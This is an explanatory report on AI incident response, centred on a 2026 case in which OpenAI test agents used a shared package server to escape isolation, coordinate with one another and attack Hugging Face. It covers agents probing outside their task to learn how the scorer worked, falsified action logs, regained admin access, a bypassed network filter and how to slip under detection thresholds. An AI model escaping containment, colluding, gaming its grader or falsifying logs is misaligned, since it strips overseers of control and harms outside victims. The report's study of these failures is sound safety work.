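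METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a search for solutions to the tasks. METR had a model classify 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model labeled about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI notes that in many cases agents kept attacking days after they had the right flag, which fits METR's reading better.

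Hundreds of copies tried to fool a scorer that they wrongly assumed would check how they had obtained their flags. OpenAI's version of the test never checked this, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

Neither company found any intent to cause damage. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent was mapping out what it could do and behaving fairly cautiously.

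### What the copies shared

| Shared part | What it contributed | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Package server | The way onto the internet and the place for messages | Established by both reports |
| Research model | About 95% of the agents involved ran on it | METR's estimate from transcripts |
| Impossible tasks | A reason to look for another way to pass | Counts are firm, the causal role is an inference |
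| Training | Habits of probing the surroundings and leaving messages | OpenAI's inference |
| Idea of the scorer | A reason to go on after finding the flag | Visible in the agents' written reasoning |

The package server had the same role as the document reader in the invoice service. OpenAI had installed it partly as a protection, so that agents would not have to contact the internet directly. A fault tree with one branch for "agent reaches the internet" and another for "agents communicate" would have had this server at the bottom of both.

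The impossible tasks were also a common cause. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board.

The evidence on training is more indirect. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task and sometimes earned a reward for it. OpenAI thinks this made the July behaviour more likely. The timing is consistent with this, but nobody has trained a similar model without those rewards to see whether it would behave differently.

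### Was the failure on anyone's list?

OpenAI had planned for part of this, designing the environment to prevent uncontrolled internet access. The risks it lists for those controls do not include agents in separate tests working together, although one of its teams had seen an agent do something similar by late May. OpenAI had this near miss on record, but not where the people deciding on the restart after the July outage would find it. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant.

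OpenAI also knew that persistence was a risk in general. In a post of 20 July, it described an earlier model, built to work alone for very long periods, whose unwanted behaviour the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, and restored access under monitoring. This response is close to what a good plan would include, but it was for a different model in limited use.

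### Alarms without a trigger

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, an alarm alerted responders to unusual network activity. They traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The monitor had worked and the diagnosis was right, but OpenAI had no contingency plan under which this finding would trigger a response.

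Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely accepts the criticism and writes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Staff did act on 5 July, though. They took the server offline that day, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and told the server's developer about the weakness.

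But they treated the event as a server fault. The rebuilt server no longer had the known weakness, and on 6 July it blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses, but by 8 July agents had found a different weakness. The repair also didn't change the model, which had been in training while the first message board was in use. Wiping the server erased the messages but not any habits the model had learned from them.

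### Who found it first

Hugging Face had cut the agents off six days before OpenAI's alarm on 19 July and had reported the intrusion to the police by the 16th, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the 17th, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On the 19th, a monitor noticed unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's internal systems, which agents had attacked. That alarm wasn't directly about Hugging Face either. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The attribution is solid because Hugging Face's investigation also turned up OpenAI's server name and an outside account that the agents had used. If the agents hadn't attacked OpenAI's own systems, the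 company might have taken much longer to connect them to the attack on Hugging Face.

Five and a half hours passed between that alarm and the first steps to stop the tests. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine that the package server ran on.

### Did the safeguards fail independently?

Several safeguards were not running, so the attack did not depend on them failing. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests, as is usual in such tests. It had also left out the standard instructions and the automatic reviewer that its products use, and the monitors that read a model's reasoning did not cover these tests. The tests therefore relied mostly on isolation, and one shared server provided a way around it.

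OpenAI later checked what the missing layers would have done. With the instructions and software from its products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. The reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, and the current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the monitor would have worked at the time. OpenAI improved it afterwards using the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so it was likely to do well on the same incident. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody did on 27 June.

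A hundredfold reduction in each agent's chance of finding a way out can also help much less when agents share what they find. Suppose that each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, so that on average 20 will find one. If the new safeguards cut that chance to 1 in 100,000, the average falls to 0.2, but the chance that at least one agent finds a way out is still about 18%. If that agent can tell the others, all of them may know the route in nearly one test out of five. The safeguard that stops agents from sharing what they find is therefore worth having even if each agent has become much better behaved.

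### How far the evidence goes

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, agreed the seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from the report. Training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response were out of scope. An investigator with legal powers could have traced the events back to May. However, OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it far more data than at first, and METR says the company removed nothing important beyond what the report discloses.

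There was too much text for anyone to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to search and summarise it. A planner would normally choose a model from another family for this. METR caught Sol making mistakes and taking the agents' point of view too readily, and says it cannot rule out that Sol misled it.

The two reports also seem to conflict about the logs. METR found false records of what an agent had done in about 7% of its transcripts, though as far as it could tell, these were all small trials. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if the monitors use a different record from the one METR received.

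METR had already proposed a remedy for some of these limits in July. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI shut down the tests and the model in stages over ten days. It stopped the running tests on 19 July. On the 20th it blocked new ones, cut network access and removed the package server from the environment. By the 23rd it had shut down the work it knew of that used the research model's family, and on the 25th it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On the 29th it found and shut down a saved version it had missed. The government practices of October 2026 recommend pausing similar agents from the start, which requires knowing where every copy is.

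Stopping the copies was not enough, because they had left keys and code in the server's storage. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found these and used them to regain administrator access. They did not need the same weights as the first group or any contact with it. The inventory should therefore include shared storage areas, and staff have to clean them before a restart.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said it had not paused all research, training or products. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI expects the new controls to increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%.

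The new rules add the trigger that was missing in June. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, since nobody has to prove there is danger before stopping.

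An hour may still be too long to respond. On 11 July, Hugging Face's credentials were on the message board 26 minutes after the first server disclosed them. A team that took the full hour would have acted too late to prevent that, though it could have prevented most of the spread that followed. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

### The restart and the September incident

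OpenAI said that before resuming its largest run, it would train and test at a smaller scale, check its safeguards and gather more evidence about the model's behaviour. These checks are sensible, but OpenAI did not specify in its 26 August account any result that would have kept the run on hold. The company restarted the run two days later.

The repair was tested in practice on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on network traffic and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported, citing OpenAI's account. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

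Isolation had failed again less than a month after the restart, through another gap in the controls on outgoing traffic. OpenAI responded better this time. In July it had started with one test and spent ten days finding everything related to it. In September it extended the stop to other capable models, even though the agent had done far less harm. Critics can fairly point out that the August checks missed this gap. OpenAI can answer that no set of checks finds every gap, and that its new rules were meant to produce a broad pause.

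Later in September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests.

OpenAI said it would end the wider pause only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's confidence, so a measurable condition would be better. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent runs without an escape would still allow up to 20 escapes in a test with 20,000 agents. OpenAI would need about 60,000 runs without an escape, with agents that actively look for new routes, to bring that figure down to one.

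## Rehearsing the plan and coordinating with others

OpenAI took ten days in July 2026 to find and stop every version of the model behind the attack on Hugging Face. A written plan can't show how long such a stop will take, because it covers only the copies its writers know about. In *Train as you fight*, West and Gologorsky (2026) argue that government agencies need realistic exercises to find blind spots that checklists and response plans miss. Experts who met in Athens in 2025 had a similar worry about AI incidents, and The Future Society's (2026) account of the meeting includes the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only".

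### Three kinds of exercise

In a tabletop exercise, the people named in the plan talk through an invented incident. An organiser announces one development at a time, and each person explains what they would do, with which tool and on whose authority. The invoice company might learn that its duty manager believes only the finance director can stop the assistant, although the plan gives the duty manager that power. But the exercise doesn't test whether the pause command works, because nobody runs it.

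Tabletop exercises take little time. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute version in which players make decisions about a fictional AI system. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends preparing a decision tree that records what a company can isolate without breaking its service, and the harm that doing nothing would cause. A tabletop exercise is a good first test of such a tree.

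An unannounced drill tests whether staff notice a problem they aren't expecting. The company's head of security could add invented suppliers to the records, then submit invoices with hidden instructions that make the assistant email those suppliers' bank details to an address the company controls. One senior manager also knows about the drill and can call it off if a real incident begins or somebody is about to ring the police. Some drills should take place during the month-end rush, when the clerk has the least time to spare.

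In a live shutdown test, the company stops the assistant during real work and carries on without it. This can reveal a service that nobody knew depended on the assistant, or a copy that starts itself again. The restart is part of the test, because 41 copies that resume at the same moment may overload the document reader. A full shutdown costs about $4,000, as much as a false alarm, so the company can afford one a year. The company should decide beforehand what would make it end the test early, and begin with a few copies in a quiet hour. A hospital that uses AI to check prescriptions should have pharmacists doing the checks before it switches anything off.

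### What to measure

Suppose the company runs the unannounced drill and gets these results.

| Measure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 6 minutes | The filter needed six flagged emails |
| Time to decide | 12 minutes more | The duty manager was in a meeting |
| Share of copies stopped | 38 of 41 at once, the rest after another 24 minutes | Three copies belonged to another department and used a different email account |
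| Service kept running | 60 of 80 urgent invoices paid on time | The clerk needed an hour to get into the bank's website |

If all 41 copies together leak $100,000 a minute and 38 of them (93%) are stopped immediately, the other three would still leak about $176,000 in 24 minutes. The company should therefore record how long the remaining copies ran as well as how many there were. It also needs a better inventory to find such copies sooner, and a deputy who can make decisions while the duty manager is in a meeting.

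Drills are much better at finding faults than at proving that a response is reliable. After four successful drills in a row, the exact form of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate. A company that drills every quarter could pass every drill in a year even if its response fails half the time.

### An hour without the login service

The most useful exercises for correlated failures disable several systems at once. In this tabletop example, the invoice company's login service fails, which disables two safeguards, the email filter and the monitor, along with the usual means of communication. Copies of the assistant that have already logged in keep working and can still send email.

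| Minute | What the organiser announces | What the players must work out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The login service is down, and so are staff chat, email and the phone directory | How to reach one another |
| 2 | The email filter has gone silent, and the automatic pause fails because it needs a login | How else to stop 41 copies |
| 5 | The monitor can't open the list of orders and passes every draft | Whether the clerk should approve anything |
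| 15 | A supplier phones reception to ask why a stranger has its bank details | How reception finds the duty manager |
| 25 | The AI provider will suspend the account only for a caller with a security code, which is stored behind the login | Who has another copy of the code |
| 45 | The login service returns, with 80 urgent invoices waiting | Whether the conditions for a restart are met |

The plan's trigger works here, since two minutes of silence from the filter should prompt a stop. But the stop fails because it depends on the same login service as the safeguards. The company could fix this with an emergency account that doesn't use that service, a printed list of mobile numbers, and a monitor that holds drafts when it can't check them.

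The scenario is more likely than it looks, because a single fault in the login service is enough to cause it.

The security training organisation SANS asks whether a company has rehearsed two severe incidents in the same week, and whether it could switch to computing resources it controls if its AI provider refused to process evidence during an incident.

### The exercises so far

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held the first of its AI exercises in June 2024. More than 50 experts from government and industry met at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia, SecurityWeek reports. A participant's account from Cisco lists OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the NSA among the participants in the series. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents in the second exercise, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense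 Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

The first exercise concentrated on incidents that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems connected with it. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) distinguishes such attacks on AI from harm caused by the AI's own use or malfunction. The attack on Hugging Face was the second kind. A team that has rehearsed only for attacks on AI will look for an intruder when the source may be its own test run.

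The research organisation RAND has rehearsed more extreme cases. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues report on a "robot insurgency" scenario from RAND's series of exercises about the day after artificial general intelligence arrives.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also been privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They expect a large cyber attack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

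The planning Curi describes is mostly political. It focuses on educating members of Congress, because the executives want to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. That may be sensible for the companies, but it wouldn't help restore services such as electricity. OpenAI's exercises may well cover the technical response too, though its brief statement describes discussion and doesn't mention drills or live shutdowns.

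### When several companies share the cause

A company with an excellent plan can still be the last to learn that it needs to use it. Suppose four developers use the same testing contractor, whose environment has a hidden fault, and each developer has a 10% chance of noticing the fault in any week. On its own, a developer needs ten weeks on average. If the four notice independently and tell one another at once, the chance that at least one notices in a given week is

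1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%,

and all four know after about three weeks on average. If they keep quiet, the last of them finds out after about 20 weeks.

An outside agency can also see a pattern that no single victim can. In November 2026, CISA revised its incident form to help analysts spot attacks on different organisations that may be linked (Help Net Security, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*, 2026). The form uses terms from a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that two victims describe the same method in the same words. For AI incidents, it would also be useful to record the model's version, its provider and any testing contractor, because the shared cause may be in one of those.

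Companies' plans can also interfere with one another, as when every customer of a failed AI provider switches to the same backup provider. A company can't discover this kind of problem by rehearsing alone.

### A registry of responses

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry where companies and agencies would compare their plans in advance. A public authority would run it, and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what would make them act, what they would do, and what staff or money they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and overlaps in the plans.

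For example, a developer might file a plan to have its cloud provider cut an agent's network access within 15 minutes. The provider might state in its own filing that it acts only on a request from two people the developer has named in advance. If the developer has never named anyone, a reviewer who reads both filings can spot the problem before the companies discover it during an emergency.

Mengesha gives a mainly economic explanation for why firms prepare too little. Suppose readiness would cost a developer $5 million a year and prevent $20 million in expected losses, of which only $2 million would fall on the developer. Society would gain $15 million, but the developer would lose $3 million. Fixed triggers also limit managers' freedom in a crisis and weaken their position in negotiations with regulators and competitors. Triggers that go off too often damage trust in the system, but harm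 builds up if they go off too rarely. Even good indicators become less reliable unless someone keeps paying for the data and the analysts.

Uncertainty about what others will do makes coordination harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed.

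One objection to the registry is that companies won't want rivals or foreign governments to read about their weaknesses. Mengesha would make the scenarios widely available but share the responses only with the parties that need them. This would probably satisfy a cloud provider more easily than it would satisfy two competing developers.

Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they lack the means or the intention to carry out. A drill is the obvious way to catch them. Mengesha also suggests that companies post a bond, which they lose if their trigger occurs and they don't act. The bond has to be large, because a company that would lose $50 million by pausing would rather forfeit $1 million. Someone outside the company must also be able to tell whether the trigger has occurred. Filing a good plan could bring lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for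 government contracts.

An adversary who can read a plan can work around it. The invoice company's stop triggers when six emails are flagged within ten minutes, and harmless emails cause an average of 0.5 flags in that time. A thief who didn't know this would send one email a minute and lose access after about six. If the thief knew the threshold, they could send three every ten minutes and take all 30 in 100 minutes, with about an 87% chance of never setting off the alarm. The company should therefore share what it will do and whom it will call, but keep the exact numbers secret, including from its own AI agents.

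Mengesha concedes that nothing in the proposal guarantees that anyone will comply. He argues for starting with an imperfect registry now rather than waiting for a perfect one, and says a first version needs only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewer and regular tabletop exercises. That version seems worth trying because it needs few resources and could expose conflicts like the one over the two named people. But the case for it rests on comparisons with nuclear safety and pandemic planning, and Mengesha notes that countries' capacity to carry out the International Health Regulations still lags behind their commitments.

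### Who reports what, and how fast

Reporting rules cover the narrower task of telling someone about an incident after it has happened. The last three practices in the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA concern reporting. The table lists them with the main rules for AI developers and a pending American rule for critical infrastructure.

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
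| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models: serious incidents | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers: critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
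| | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers: safety incidents | New York State | 72 hours |
| Practice 8 | Organisations that train or test agents: compromised systems, timelines and transcripts | Affected parties | Voluntary |
| Practice 9 | The same organisations: control incidents and near misses | NIST and NSA, after any legally required reports | Voluntary |
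| Practice 10 | The same organisations: details of incidents | The public, where appropriate | As early as feasible |
| CIRCIA rule (pending) | Companies in 16 critical sectors, with exceptions for many small ones: substantial cyber incidents | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment |

The last row comes from National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, which says the rule is expected to take effect in early 2027. A Senate bill would also give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA.

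Reports under the first three rules go to governments. Only practice 8 is mainly about the victims, including those whose systems an agent only passed through on the way to its target, as National Law Review explains. But practice 8 is voluntary. A customer can require notification in its contract with an AI provider, but an organisation attacked by an unknown company's agent has no such contract.

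Practice 9 is particularly useful for finding shared causes because it covers near misses and calls for organisations to explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as list the systems it compromised. SB 53 requires less, since most of its categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody, even if the same fault existed at three other companies.

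Sources disagree on how quickly AI providers should report incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give providers at most 24 hours to notify a government agency, so that the agency could coordinate an emergency response. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis and against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond.

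As the forum says, a company can't explain a complicated failure in a day, but other companies don't need the explanation to protect themselves. A first notice could be three sentences on what happened, which model and contractor were involved, and what the company has stopped. The analysis could follow weeks later, much as signatories of the EU Code send an initial report and a final one.

### Eighty-four days

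Delays have been far longer than any deadline in the table. One of OpenAI's agents breached the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and the company told Australia 84 days later, according to the opinion piece in TechRadar. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a developer may tell a victim privately before it confirms anything in public.

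Neither delay proves that a developer would have broken a rule. The EU, California and New York all count their reporting deadlines from when the developer learns of the incident or determines that one has occurred. A company that takes 80 days to notice a breach and four days to report it would meet the EU Code's five-day limit. Such a deadline gives a company no reason to look harder for incidents. Regulators could partly correct this by requiring companies to report when the incident happened and when they noticed it, and by comparing the gap across developers.

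The whole delay matters to a victim because organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. With that limit, Australia would have had six days left to save its records of the breach. Any of Google's three victims that first heard after four months would have lost theirs.

### NIST's workshop and what follows

The standards institute NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, and more than 400 people took part. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the workshop report on 2 November. The report covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. Participants wanted responsibilities divided more clearly among developers, vendors and users. They also disagreed with a simple rule to keep everything, because the prompts and outputs that investigators need may contain private information.

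ExecutiveGov reports that participants also called for stronger contract terms on when a vendor must report an incident and what it must do. They discussed tabletop exercises on agent failures, which the first CISA exercise largely left out.

NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also plans a standing community that would exchange lessons and could hold tabletop exercises. MeriTalk notes that the plan sets no deadlines, so companies that want to rehearse in 2027 will probably have to write their own scenarios.

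Coordination between governments is at an even earlier stage. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue and an AI incident channel with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

Such a channel could matter a great deal if agents from one country attacked systems in the other, because without it the victim might mistake a runaway test for a deliberate attack. For the channel to work, both sides need to agree on what counts as an incident and have someone on duty who can reach the developers. Waymo had a hotline during the San Francisco blackout, but the city's dispatchers spent most of their calls to it on hold. Regular test calls between Washington and Beijing, including some at night, would show whether calls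 are answered promptly.
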